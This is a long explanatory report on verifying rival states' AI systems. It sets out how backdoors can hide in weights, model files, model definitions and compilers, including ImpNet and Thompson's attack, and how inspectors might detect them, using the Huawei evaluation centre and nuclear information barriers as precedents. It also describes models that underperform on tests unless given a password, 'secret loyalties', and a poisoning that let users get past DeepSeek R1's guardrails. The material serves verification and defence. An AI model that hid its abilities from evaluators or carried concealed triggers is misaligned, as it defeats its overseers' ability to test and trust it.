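# Can rival countries verify each other's AI systems? Backdoors in models, the software that runs them, and agent scaffolding

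## What would a country have to check before trusting a rival's AI?

In international politics, verification means checking whether another state keeps its agreements. States have done this for decades with missiles, warheads and chemical plants. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are less familiar to inspect because they consist of files of numbers and code whose behaviour can depend on a condition that only the author knows. A country might want to run a rival's AI model, confirm that a rival's AI obeys a rule, or share a system with the rival. In each case, it would first want to rule out hidden behaviour without relying on the rival's assurances.

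The literature borrows the terms *prover* and *verifier* from computer security. The prover is the party whose AI system or claim is under examination, and the verifier is the party that wants evidence and does not trust the prover. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies the terms to governments as well as companies. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) points out that a state may have to be both prover and verifier at once, and assumes that states will try to demonstrate compliance while also looking for ways around the checks.

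The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Experts built a detector that told the two apart by their neutron signatures. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes this example of successful verification but finds no comparable method for AI. It argues that attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks have not yet produced evidence that experts would all accept as conclusive.

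Governments have begun to make promises that would need such a method. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account was looser. The state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi spoke of ensuring that AI "remains under human control". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

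### Three cases

What a country would have to check depends largely on who has the model's *weights* (the numbers, learned in training, that determine what a neural network computes) and whose hardware they run on. In the table, A is the country with doubts and B is its rival.

| Case | Who holds the weights | Who controls the hardware | Who fears what |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) A runs B's model on its own machines | A has a copy | A | A fears a backdoor in what it received |
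| (a) A uses B's model over a network | B | B | A fears a backdoor, a quiet swap of the model, copying of its data and a cut-off; B fears resale and misuse |
| (b) B must convince A that B's own AI obeys a rule | B | B | A fears cheating; B fears that the inspection will expose its secrets |
| (c) A and B both rely on one system | A joint body, or both states | A joint body, or a site that both guard | Each fears that the other has built in an advantage |

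A country that downloads a model can cut it off from the internet and study it for as long as it likes, but it usually can't see how the model was trained, because the developer keeps the training data. If country A can only use the model over a network, on country B's hardware, it can't isolate the model or study it freely either. Harack and colleagues suggest that B could send A parallel streams of evidence from its hardware to show that the machines run in the agreed configuration, that B's agents have not altered them, and that nobody copies A's data without permission. They also warn A against building valuable infrastructure on access that B has made no serious commitment to maintain.

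In case (b), which includes the Shenzhen understanding, the rule might require B to test its most capable models for dangerous abilities, stop work on a model that fails, or restrict models specialised for military purposes. According to Baker and colleagues, the verifier must check that the AI activity B declares complies with the rule and that B has no undeclared activity. A faultless inspection of one data centre achieves little if B runs a different model in another. Baker and colleagues' proposals cover only AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips for months, so a small military deployment could escape most of them. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. They expect that even then, states could verify rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a limited extent.

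They are much more optimistic about case (c), and rate agreements to pool AI resources as already highly verifiable. They base this rating on international institutions' record of showing members where pooled money and equipment go. But checking whether the shared model itself is free of hidden behaviour means verifying computations, and for that they refer back to the rules they consider unverifiable today.

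### An invented example

Suppose that rival countries A and B have agreed not to train models above a certain size. Each keeps records of which jobs ran in its data centres, on which chips, for how long, and how much electricity they used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a data centre, trusted by both sides, that would rerun a small section of a declared training run and report whether the results match, without leaking details of the model. But somebody has to decide which sections to rerun, and the records are too long for any team of inspectors to read. The two countries therefore consider using an AI model trained by B's engineers, the best one available. It would have access to tools, screen both sides' records in a sealed room, and pass on a short list of jobs that need explaining.

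This is a harder version of case (c) because each state writes the records that the model will process. A state with something to hide therefore also controls part of the model's input.

### One request, from prompt to tool call

An official in the sealed room types a request to compare last week's job log from one hall with that hall's electricity readings, and to list any job that drew power like a training run but was labeled as something else.

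The *scaffolding* handles the request first. It consists of the prompts, templates, tools, memory and linking program around the model that make it an agent, a system that can act as well as answer. The scaffolding uses a template to combine the official's words with standing instructions, a description of each available tool and any notes from earlier sessions into one long text.

The next thing to check is the *inference software*, the code that turns weights and an input into an output. It cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a number. One part of this software, the *model definition*, specifies which table of weights multiplies which numbers, in what order, and what happens to the product. Another part, the compiler, translates those steps into routines for a particular chip, which does the multiplication. The result is a score for every token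 that might come next. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

After a few dozen rounds, the text contains a line in a fixed format that names a tool and a file, in this case the job log. The file hasn't been opened yet, because the weights only help produce text. A program in the scaffolding has to find the line, check that the rules permit the action, and run the tool. The scaffolding then adds the log's contents to the text, and the cycle repeats until the output is an answer for the official.

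Hidden behaviour could sit in the weights, the tools, the software that runs the model, or the chip. The weights might produce "nothing unusual" whenever a certain job name appears in the log. A tool might delete the line with that name before the text reaches the weights, in which case even a thorough study of the weights would find nothing wrong. The software might pick a token other than the one the model's scores favour. Harack and colleagues note that a supplier could secretly modify chips before delivery. They add that a claim about a digital system is typically only as credible as every layer beneath it, with some cryptographic proofs as the main exception.

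The main distinction in Microsoft's research on scanning language models is between tampering with code and tampering with weights. Tampering with code is a familiar malware problem, and traditional security practice is the first defence. Tampering with weights leaves no malicious instruction for a scanner to find, because the model has in effect learned a conditional rule during training.

### What counts as a backdoor

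A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour, planted on purpose, that appears only under a condition its author knows. The *trigger* is the input or circumstance that sets it off, such as a phrase, a date, a file name or the presence of a particular tool. Each part of this definition excludes something that looks similar.

A model may fail badly on a rare kind of log by accident, because its training data held few like it. Microsoft notes that benign failures can also produce behaviour that seems normal in most cases and changes under specific conditions, so an inspector who finds such a change can't yet conclude that someone planted it. Nor can the inspector point to anything in the weights that shows intent. If B discovers an accidental flaw in the screening model, tells nobody and later writes its logs to exploit it, the flaw becomes as useful to B as a backdoor.

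If B announces that its model will not discuss certain political subjects, A can test how far the refusals extend and decide whether they matter for reading electricity records. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, counts undisclosed bias as an attack when somebody has poisoned the training data to produce it. IAPS considers this the least worrying kind of attack because it shows up in standard evaluations. Backdoors, according to the paper, can stay inactive throughout an evaluation and activate only in certain deployments.

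The institute also describes "secret loyalties", in which a model works for an attacker's interests across many situations without needing a particular trigger. It judged that current models lacked the abilities for this but might soon acquire them. A model with secret loyalties falls outside the definition of a backdoor, so a search for triggers could correctly find none even though the model serves the attacker.

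Someone other than the rival government can also plant a backdoor. IAPS reports that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, put a backdoor into DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, by placing text in public code repositories that the developer used for training. The backdoor let users get past the model's safety guardrails. B can therefore sincerely declare that its model is clean without knowing that it contains a backdoor.

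How much a verifier can find out depends on its access. With *black-box* access it can only query the model, while with *white-box* access it can also examine the weights and code. Baker and colleagues list several limits of querying a rival's public AI product. The verifier cannot see deployments that are not public. A dishonest operator might recognise the tests, perhaps by the wording of the prompts or the network address they come from, and serve special answers, though Baker and colleagues add that recognising a test may be difficult. The verifier also learns little from the answers about how the model was developed, such as whether its safeguards were always weak or somebody trained them away. White-box access helps with some of these problems, but it requires the prover to reveal its most valuable secrets.

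### Three meanings of "verified"

When an official announces that experts have verified a rival's AI, the word can stand for any of three claims.

The *identity* claim is that the weights, software and scaffolding in use are the ones B described or inspectors examined. The *no-backdoor* claim is that none of those parts contains hidden behaviour of the kind defined above. The *conduct* claim is that the system will behave acceptably in the job A has for it.

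Evidence for one of these claims can leave the others unproven. If B plants a backdoor in the screening model before declaring it, an identity check will still correctly confirm that the model in the sealed room is the declared one. A model with no backdoor may still misread half the logs. The conduct claim may also hold where the no-backdoor claim fails. For example, a backdoor that makes a model write insecure software does no harm in a system that can only output a list of job numbers. A can therefore limit what the system is able to do instead of proving what it contains.

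In case (b), though, the conduct claim tends to depend on the no-backdoor claim. Suppose the rule forbids models that score above some level on a test of dangerous skills. Harack and colleagues describe a model that substantially underperforms unless the query contains a password. If inspectors test such a model without the password, it scores low and B appears to comply. The score is accurate for the locked model, but the inspectors still don't know what the model can do when B enters the password.

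### Proving a negative

To verify the identity claim, A needs one successful comparison between the system declared and the system in use, though making sure that nobody swaps it afterwards is a further task. The no-backdoor claim is logically harder to verify, even before any technical difficulties. A single input that sets off hidden behaviour proves that a backdoor exists, but ruling one out means establishing that no possible input would do so.

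There are too many possible inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^10, or 10^50, possible prompts that are only ten tokens long. A verifier that tried a billion of them per second would need about 3 × 10^33 years. The job logs in the example would run to many thousands of tokens.

Testing a random sample of inputs can show that accidental flaws are rare, but it can't rule out a backdoor. If a verifier draws *n* inputs at random and none of them misfires, it can say with 95 per cent confidence that the misfire rate is below roughly 3/*n*, so a million clean tests put the rate under three in a million. That bound holds only for inputs that resemble the sample, and the owner of a trigger can choose when to use it. B writes its own job logs, so it can insert the trigger into them on the day it needs the backdoor to work.

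The count of 10^50 overstates the difficulty of finding crude backdoors. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often work, and that in some models a single token from the trigger was enough, which would cut the search to 100,000 attempts. But these were test backdoors in models of at most 14 billion parameters. A state that expects an inspection has good reason to make its backdoor activate on a condition that no short phrase approximates.

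A proof can rule something out without checking every case. For example, no even number above two is prime, because all of them are divisible by two. People who review source code partly hope to reason the same way, since they can follow a program's branches. A model's weights have no branches to follow, so a verifier would need some other argument that covers all inputs.

Arms inspectors have long had to deal with negative claims. Harack and colleagues identify three practices that make these claims manageable. Inspectors start from declared sites and objects, because these are few and concrete. They also look for omissions and inconsistencies in the declarations. Finally, they count things that exist in limited supply. The more of a country's computing power they can account for, the less remains for forbidden uses. Nobody expects these practices to provide certainty. Defending the INF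 Treaty before Congress in 1988, US Secretary of State George Shultz said that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification".

Those habits suit the search for undeclared data centres, which need chips and power, but they work poorly for finding a backdoor inside a model. B will not declare its backdoor, a dormant one produces no inconsistency to notice, and it uses up nothing scarce that an inspector knows how to count. The INF inspectors also had an easier task, since they had to tell one known missile from another, whereas A's experts would be looking for a behaviour that nobody has described to them, under a condition they would have to guess.

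## How do rivals check ordinary software, and how well does it work?

A country that inspects a rival's ordinary software also has to show that something is absent, but it has the advantage that people wrote the program in a language other people can read. An inspector who obtains this text, the *source code*, can look for hidden conditions directly instead of guessing which input might trigger them.

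### Reading the source

In a source review, inspectors trace what a program does with the data it receives. Wherever the program can take one of two paths, they check what determines the choice and whether the program's declared job explains it. A login program, for example, has an obvious reason to compare the typed password with the stored one. If it also accepts one fixed password for every account, it has a backdoor, and any careful reader can find the line responsible. Once inspectors have accepted one version, they can concentrate on what changes in the next.

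A reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour would need 5,000 hours, or about three working years, to read a million lines of code. A backdoor may also look like an ordinary programming mistake, in which case the reviewer can report the flaw but can't tell whether someone put it there on purpose.

Rivals must also agree to show each other their source code. In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) thinks states are unlikely to open an entire military system to inspectors, so he proposes opening only the parts that a rule concerns. In an armed drone, inspectors would read the code that fires the weapon and trace where its commands come from. The operating system could stay closed. If a command could have come from a closed part, inspectors would have to assume that AI might have sent it.

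### From the source to the running program

Before a computer runs source code, a compiler translates it into a *binary*, a file of machine instructions that few people can read. Inspectors who have approved the source code still need evidence that the binary on the rival's machines came from that source code.

Inspectors could compile the approved source themselves and compare the result with the shipped binary, but the two files often differ even when everyone is honest. For example, one compiler writes the current date into its output, and another gives different results on different runs. The inspectors must then show that each difference is harmless. Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010, first presented in 2005) describes this as extremely difficult when an adversary is involved.

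A *reproducible build* removes the differences in advance. The developer records the exact version of every tool, fixes the settings, the date and the order of the files, and hands over these instructions with the source. Anyone who follows them gets an identical binary. Two rivals can each build the program on their own territory and compare *hashes*, short fingerprints that change if any character in a file changes. If the supplier added something to the binary after the review, the hashes won't match.

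A match is weaker evidence than it seems, because both sides probably used the same compiler. The compiler is itself a binary that somebody had to compile.

### A backdoor that no source contains

Paul Karger and Roger Schell pointed out this weakness in 1974, in a study of the Multics operating system's security for the US Air Force. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, made it famous ten years later in a lecture called "Reflections on Trusting Trust".

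In Thompson's argument, an attacker alters a compiler so that it adds a secret password to the binary whenever it compiles the login program. The login program's source stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source will see the alteration. The attacker therefore adds a second alteration, which makes the compiler insert both alterations into the binary whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker can then delete both from the compiler's source. Each compiler binary will still pass them on to the next, although no source code contains them.

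Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs, and the group never noticed. He also tampered with the disassembler, the tool that displays a binary's instructions, to hide the change. He concluded that no amount of source code review can protect people who run untrusted code. The essay *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI* points out that the backdoor still exists in the machine instructions, where someone skilled at reading them could find it. Wheeler considers such a search impractical for modern compilers because they are too large and change too often.

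A reproducible build does not protect against this. If A and B both use the altered compiler, they get the same binary with the same backdoor, and their hashes match. Mittelsteadt's plan for the drone has a related gap. Wheeler notes that an attacker can hide the trigger in the operating system or shared libraries instead of the compiler, so a closed operating system could change what the firing code does even if the inspectors' copy of that code is clean.

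### Compiling with a second compiler

Thompson's attack relies on every new compiler descending from the altered one. Wheeler counters this by using an unrelated compiler, a method he calls diverse double-compiling. He credits the basic idea to a short message that Henry Spencer posted in 1998.

Let X be the suspect compiler's binary, S its supposed source, and T a different compiler that the inspector has reason to trust. c(S, T) is the binary produced by compiling S with T. In the simplest case, where X is supposed to have compiled itself, the check works as follows.

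1. Compile S with X and confirm that the result is X again. An altered compiler can pass this test too, but if the test fails, the inspector doesn't yet control everything that affects the build.
2. Compile S with T. The new binary, c(S, T), will look different from X because T translates differently, but it should behave exactly as S prescribes.
3. Use this new binary to compile S once more, which gives c(S, c(S, T)).
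4. Compare the result with X, bit by bit.

If X is an honest translation of S, then X and c(S, T) are two versions of the same compiler. They must produce the same output from the same input, so

c(S, c(S, T)) = c(S, X) = X.

Wheeler compares this to giving two compilers a small program that adds 2 and 2. The binaries will differ, but both will print 4. The suspect compiler plays no part in the second and third steps, so it can't insert anything into the result. If X contains code that S doesn't account for, the final comparison will show a difference.

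The method works only if T handles the programming language in the way S requires, the settings are the same throughout, and the compiler is *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. The inspector must also have reason to believe that T, the computers used for the test, and the tool that compares the files don't contain the same backdoor. T may be slow and faulty, and may even contain backdoors, as long as they don't affect this computation.

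Inspectors can make the assumption more likely to hold by choosing a T that shares as little as possible with X. They might use a different chip and operating system. Or they might use a compiler much older than X, since an attacker would have struggled to prepare it for a program that did not yet exist. Wheeler warns them to take old software from protected original copies, because someone could have tampered with a version downloaded today.

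The method suits rivals well because they don't have to agree on a trusted compiler. A can use one it wrote in secret, and B can use its own. If S is the source of X, both must get exactly the same file. Wheeler also suggests that trusted organisations could run the check and publish only the hashes, so that a company doesn't have to make its source public.

Wheeler's later dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), gave a formal proof of the method and applied it to four compilers, including a small one that had been deliberately corrupted and GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry. The test on GCC succeeded only after many attempts that Wheeler and a colleague had expected to work. He also found that the simple first step often fails because organisations haven't recorded everything they need to repeat their own builds.

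A successful comparison shows only that the binary matches the source, so somebody still has to read the source. It also covers only one version, so Wheeler recommends repeating the check for every release. Otherwise, an attacker could add malicious code to the compiler's source for one release and remove it from the next, while the compiler's binary kept copying it into later versions.

### Proof against a specification

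Even a careful reader can miss something in source code. For a few small programs, mathematicians have replaced the reader's judgement with a proof. The best-known example is seL4, a *kernel*. A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system and controls which parts of the computer each program may use.

Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed the original proof in 2009. They wrote a *specification*, a precise description of what the kernel may do in response to any request, and proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code can never do anything else. A computer program checked every step, and the proof covers every possible input, which no amount of testing could do. If someone had hidden a condition in those lines that made the kernel break its specification, the proof would have failed.

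The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took around 20 person-years, including time spent building tools. Designing and writing the kernel took a little over two. At the same effort per line of code, proving a million-line program correct would take about 2,300 person-years, although a later project could reuse some of the tools.

Proofs are attractive to rivals because the person who checks a proof doesn't have to trust the person who wrote it. B could spend years writing the proof, and A could then run it through its own checking program. But A would have to read the specification closely, because a proof doesn't rule out harms that the specification fails to forbid. The original proof also assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of low-level code worked correctly. Later work extended the proof to the binary on certain processors, so it no longer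 depended on the compiler.

### Britain's inspection of Huawei

The closest real case began in November 2010, when the Chinese telecoms company Huawei opened an evaluation centre in the English town of Banbury. The British government wanted to manage the risk of using Huawei equipment in national phone and broadband networks. Huawei owned the centre, but the people who worked there needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) directed the technical work.

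Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee heavily criticised the arrangement in 2013, according to the Taipei Times (2016). In 2014 the government set up an oversight board, chaired by the head of the NCSC with a Huawei executive as deputy. Ernst & Young also checked every year whether the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters, and reported no major concerns in the audit described by the HCSEC Oversight Board (2019).

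The inspectors had far more access than most states would give a rival. Huawei approved their building to hold all of its source code, and they could request equipment and build copies of the operators' networks for testing. The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and completed 39 product evaluations that year.

#### Matching the source to the product

For years, however, the inspectors couldn't show that they were reading the right code. They first tried to match source to binaries in 2011 and failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending them only the source for features that British operators had bought. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) reported that Huawei promised the complete code in December 2016 and appeared to have supplied it since 2017.

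Although the inspectors had Huawei's complete source code, the HCSEC Oversight Board wrote that it could not be confident that the source under examination was "precisely that used to build the binaries running in the UK networks". By early 2019, the inspectors had a repeatable build for one product, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks lacked. The inspectors also found that Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds and that some of its compilers could produce different binaries from the same source code. Components with the same version number sometimes differed significantly.

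Results later improved. The centre had matched eight builds by the 2020 report, and Huawei supplied another eight that met the requirement during 2020, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). Huawei also promised to do the same for every official release it sold to British carriers from December 2020. The standard was looser than Wheeler's because the two binaries had to be equivalent but not necessarily identical. In 2020 the HCSEC Oversight Board still described each match as a special project rather than a normal product of Huawei's build process.

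#### What the inspectors found

The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to operators in 2018 and significantly more in 2019. Many were basic errors with serious consequences, such as default passwords and flaws that let an outsider crash the equipment.

One investigation compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station. The older one contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions. The newer one had only six, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating from 2006. Huawei required programmers to use safe functions for copying memory, yet about 11 per cent of the direct calls were to unsafe ones. In some places programmers had redefined the name of a safe function so that it ran the unsafe one. The HCSEC Oversight Board suspected that some developers were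 hiding bad practice instead of correcting it.

In 2019 the inspectors found critical vulnerabilities in broadband equipment. Huawei corrected them on time, but the fix added a command that switched off a layer of protective checks. That year the centre also delayed giving Huawei the full details of a nationally significant vulnerability so British operators could protect themselves first.

The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference caused the defects. It blamed poor engineering and warned that a range of attackers could exploit the flaws. Its judgment is some evidence against a deliberate backdoor, but not strong evidence, because a planted flaw could have looked much like the hundreds of accidental ones, and for the first six or seven years the inspectors had not received all of the source code.

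#### Why the assurance stayed limited

In 2016 the board still considered the risks to national security sufficiently mitigated. In its 2018 report, the board said for the first time that it could no longer give this assurance (Telecoms Tech News, 2019). From then on, it offered only "limited assurance".

The weakness in the source-to-binary match was one reason. Another was that the inspectors had to examine the same product repeatedly. Britain's four operators used five different versions of Huawei's 5G base station in 2019. The centre also had no evidence that other countries used the same software, so it couldn't benefit from their inspections. The HCSEC Oversight Board saw little sign that Huawei was correcting the causes of its mistakes. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its engineering, but the NCSC never saw what it considered a credible plan. Huawei fixed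 all the vulnerabilities that the centre reported in 2020, but the board still found "no overall improvement" in its software quality that year.

How well this worked depends on the standard for verification. Mittelsteadt quotes Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who wanted to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side its benefit. The Banbury centre partly met this standard. Operators learned where their equipment was weak, and the NCSC thought it could, as a last resort, tell Huawei how to repair products already in use, but it could not say this about products it had not examined. After ten years of work by a skilled team, with a supplier that wanted to keep its customers, Britain had a good list of defects but no general assurance about Huawei's products.

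Political decisions then overtook the inspections. The United States tightened its sanctions on Huawei in May 2020, and the NCSC feared that it could no longer give enough assurance about the affected products. In July the British government said it would remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks by 2027. No annual report has appeared since 2021. City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* attributes that decision to Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary. Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* adds that it is unclear whether anyone still writes the reports. *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) describes amendments to a cyber security bill that would let ministers restrict technology providers they consider risky.

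### Measuring devices that both sides must trust

The inspectors in Banbury could read the secrets of the company they were inspecting, but nuclear inspectors usually don't have that kind of access. To confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead, they might measure the radiation coming from it. A detailed measurement would also reveal how the warhead works, which the country that owns it, known as the host, will not allow.

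An *information barrier* is a device that measures the radiation and keeps the details inside. It compares the measurement with an agreed standard and shows only a green light for a pass or a red light for a fail. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices between 1996 and 2002. The devices checked, for example, whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium had the composition typical of weapons, and whether there was more than an agreed amount.

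The host fears that the inspector has built the device to secretly record or transmit the measurement, while the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to turn on the green light whatever the container holds. If the host supplies the device, the inspector will want to take it apart afterwards, but the host won't let it leave because its memory may then contain secrets. If the inspector supplies it, the host will object before the measurement begins, because the device might record or transmit the result.

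Random selection partly solves this problem. The host can supply ten identical devices, and the inspector can pick one at random for the measurement and take the other nine home to dismantle, since they have not been exposed to anything secret. If the host has tampered with one device, the inspector has only a one-in-ten chance of picking it for the measurement. Otherwise the inspector takes it home and may discover the tampering. The more devices the host alters, the greater its risk of being caught. Inspectors can also test the chosen device on objects whose contents both sides know, including some that should produce a red light, although a device with a hidden trigger could pass those tests.

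The two sides can also build the device together. British and Norwegian scientists did this in a project that began in 2007, with Norway representing a country that has no nuclear weapons and must not learn how to make them. They kept the design simple so that each side could understand every part. A general-purpose computer would have been more convenient, but it contains far more circuitry and software than the task needs, and something could be hidden in any of the extra components.

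The physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser went further in 2019 and built an information barrier around the 6502, a processor from 1975 that powered early home computers. It has only a few thousand transistors, so specialists can examine its circuits under a microscope. Its age is also an advantage, as with the old compilers Wheeler likes, because its designers could hardly have planned to deceive warhead inspectors more than forty years later. The inspectors would still have to make sure that the chip was an old one and not a modern copy.

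### What these methods presuppose

Source review and double-compiling need human-readable source that determines what the program does. The code that runs an AI model has such a source, so inspectors can begin to check it in the usual ways, although comparing two programs that run the same model adds complications. The weights don't have one. The closest equivalent is the training data and the code that processed it, but someone who read all of it still wouldn't know which rules the model had learned.

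A proof requires an exact specification of what the software must do. Engineers can specify which program may read which part of a computer's memory, but it is much harder to specify what it means for a screening model to report every suspicious job in a log. This is only one of the obstacles to proving things about neural networks.

Inspectors also need a build they can repeat. Huawei struggled to provide one even for conventional software, where a build needs only the right files and tools. To repeat the training of a large AI model, A would need B's training data and possibly months of computing time on thousands of chips.

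Finally, the program must be small enough to review. The seL4 team could prove properties of 8,700 lines of code. Kütt and Glaser could use a 1975 processor because their device had to answer only one narrow question. Large AI models have hundreds of billions of weights, and people want them because they can answer almost any question.

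## Can the software that runs a neural network hide a backdoor?

Inspectors can check the source code and the build of inference software much as they did with Huawei's broadband equipment. But because this software does approximate arithmetic on billions of numbers, a backdoor can also be hidden outside the code, in weights that make the model misbehave only when the code rounds numbers in a certain way.

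Suppose A has received B's screening model as a set of files and wants to run it on its own machines, as in case (a).

### Loading the file

Some file formats for model weights can hold instructions as well as numbers, and the computer carries out those instructions as it opens the file. Microsoft warns that an attacker can put malware into a model file or the data attached to it, so that loading the model runs the attacker's code. That code could copy A's logs or replace the weights in memory with different ones.

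*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, describes a related attack on TensorFlow, a widely used AI library. An attacker can use the library's export functions to place operating-system commands inside a saved model. The model's predictions stay the same, so testing its answers would not reveal the commands. An inspector who studied only the weights would also miss them, because the file stores them separately from the weights.

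Malware scanners can find known kinds of malicious code. A can also insist on a file format that holds only numbers and their labels, and open the file on an isolated machine.

### The model definition

Someone who can edit the model definition can add an *architectural backdoor*, a side path of a few extra operations that detect a pattern in the input and override the rest of the network when it appears.

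Bober-Irizar and colleagues built the first architectural backdoor, in an image classifier that reacted to a checkerboard pattern. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) reports that the checkerboard could only make the classifier's answers almost random, not force a particular wrong answer, and that training the network could disable the backdoor.

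Langford and colleagues removed these limits. Their side paths contain no learned numbers, so they survive retraining, even from scratch. They can also respond to any chosen pattern. The team tested twelve types on small image classifiers using CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten classes. All twelve worked every time the trigger appeared and didn't reduce accuracy when it was absent. The typical backdoor took about nine lines of code and slowed the network by about 5 per cent.

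The team also trained the network with and without a backdoor from the same random starting point, and the two sets of weights were identical to the last bit. Even a perfect examination of the weights would therefore have missed the backdoor. The result also helps A, because it shows that the weights don't need the side path. A could discard B's definition, write a clean one from a description of the network, and load the same weights into it.

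The side path is visible in the source code, but reviewers can miss it. Langford and colleagues gave eleven people from a university computer science department two minutes with each model definition and told them it might contain a backdoor. The participants spotted 37 per cent of the backdoors and often suspected harmless code instead. Five were undergraduates and five were doctoral students, although Childress and colleagues describe the group as professional reviewers. A state would use more experienced people and give them more time, so the figure is weak evidence of how many backdoors a serious inspection would find.

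Inspectors can also narrow the search. An architectural backdoor has to read something its author can interpret without knowing the weights, usually the raw input or the final output. Only a few parts of a network handle these directly, and Langford and colleagues suggest tracing the data from there. They also recommend checking the *compiled graph*, the list of operations that remains after the compiler has rearranged the network. Software can compare this graph with a reference version and flag additions. Childress and colleagues consider this comparison a good first check but warn that it often misses logic scattered among ordinary operations.

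It is unclear how common these backdoors are outside laboratories. A scanner made by the company Protect AI has flagged files on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, because their structure resembles an architectural backdoor. Childress and colleagues treat these files as suspicious but not confirmed backdoors, because no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger their dormant branches.

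If A and B share one system, as in case (c), an altered model definition could also let one interfere with the other's requests. Servers often process several users' requests together in a *batch* to save time. The survey reports research in which an altered architecture let one user read or steer another user's answer in the same batch. The same researchers found 269 public models that accidentally leaked data between requests because of one misused operation. A and B could prevent this by never putting their requests in the same batch.

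### A malicious compiler

The next step is compilation, which allows a close equivalent of Thompson's attack on the login program. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) altered TVM, a popular compiler for AI models, so that it added a trigger detector to any model it compiled. The backdoor does not appear in the training data, the weights or the model's source code.

The team tested the backdoor on an image classifier and on BERT, an older kind of language model that labels text instead of writing it. In one demonstration, BERT was supposed to flag harmful passages, but the trigger made it approve a threatening one. The backdoor worked every time and didn't affect other inputs.

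The text trigger was an unusual spacing of a common word, which a reader would take for normal prose. It did not occur anywhere in Wikipedia. About 4.8 million spacings of that kind were possible, so a verifier that had guessed the style of the trigger could try them all. The image trigger had 2^300 possibilities, too many for any verifier to search.

Clifford and colleagues then looked for their own backdoor in the compiled BERT model, using a tool that turns machine instructions back into rough source code. The backdoor had added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function, in a program of several tens of thousands of lines. Three extra functions had revealing names, but a supplier who ships a compiled model could remove the names. The team concluded that inspectors could find the backdoor if they already knew exactly what the attack looked like, but not in general. A digital signature wouldn't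 help either, since it shows who issued a program, not whether that party's compiler inserted a backdoor.

They advise users whose safety depends on a model to reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers that nobody can verify. A should therefore compile the model itself, using a compiler whose source code its own experts have read. A can then use Wheeler's double-compiling to confirm that the compiler's binary matches that source.

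A could also translate the model with two unrelated compilers and check whether both versions give the same outputs, but the outputs usually differ slightly even if neither compiler inserts a backdoor.

### Why honest programs disagree

Computers store most fractions and large numbers approximately. The common *single-precision* format uses 32 bits per number, which is enough for about seven significant digits. Around 100 million, the nearest numbers it can represent are eight apart. If a computer adds 1 to 10^8 in this format, the result rounds back to 10^8. The order of the operations therefore matters:

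(10^8 + 1) − 10^8 = 0, but (10^8 − 10^8) + 1 = 1.

A neural network adds up long lists of products, and a chip splits each sum among many small processors. Different compilers and chips divide the work differently, which leads to slightly different rounding even when no one has tampered with the software.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, measured how compilation changed the outputs of three image classifiers, using three compilers and two kinds of processor. The outputs changed in every combination, by between about one part in a trillion and one part in a million on the models' scoring scale. None of these differences changed a classifier's answer on 100 randomly chosen pictures.

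Language models are more sensitive because they make many choices in a row. Suppose the screening model gives the token "no" a score of 12.304 and the token "one" a score of 12.303. A small rounding difference can reverse their order, so that one program writes "no jobs need explaining" and the other begins "one job". Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the two reports may have little in common.

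A should therefore compare scores instead of finished reports. It can give both programs the same text, record the scores each assigns to the possible next tokens, and then feed both the same next token, regardless of which token each scored highest. Their later scores then remain comparable even if the programs differed early on. A must also decide how large a difference in scores to accept. It can estimate this by running several programs it trusts on different machines.

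#### What a tolerance can hide

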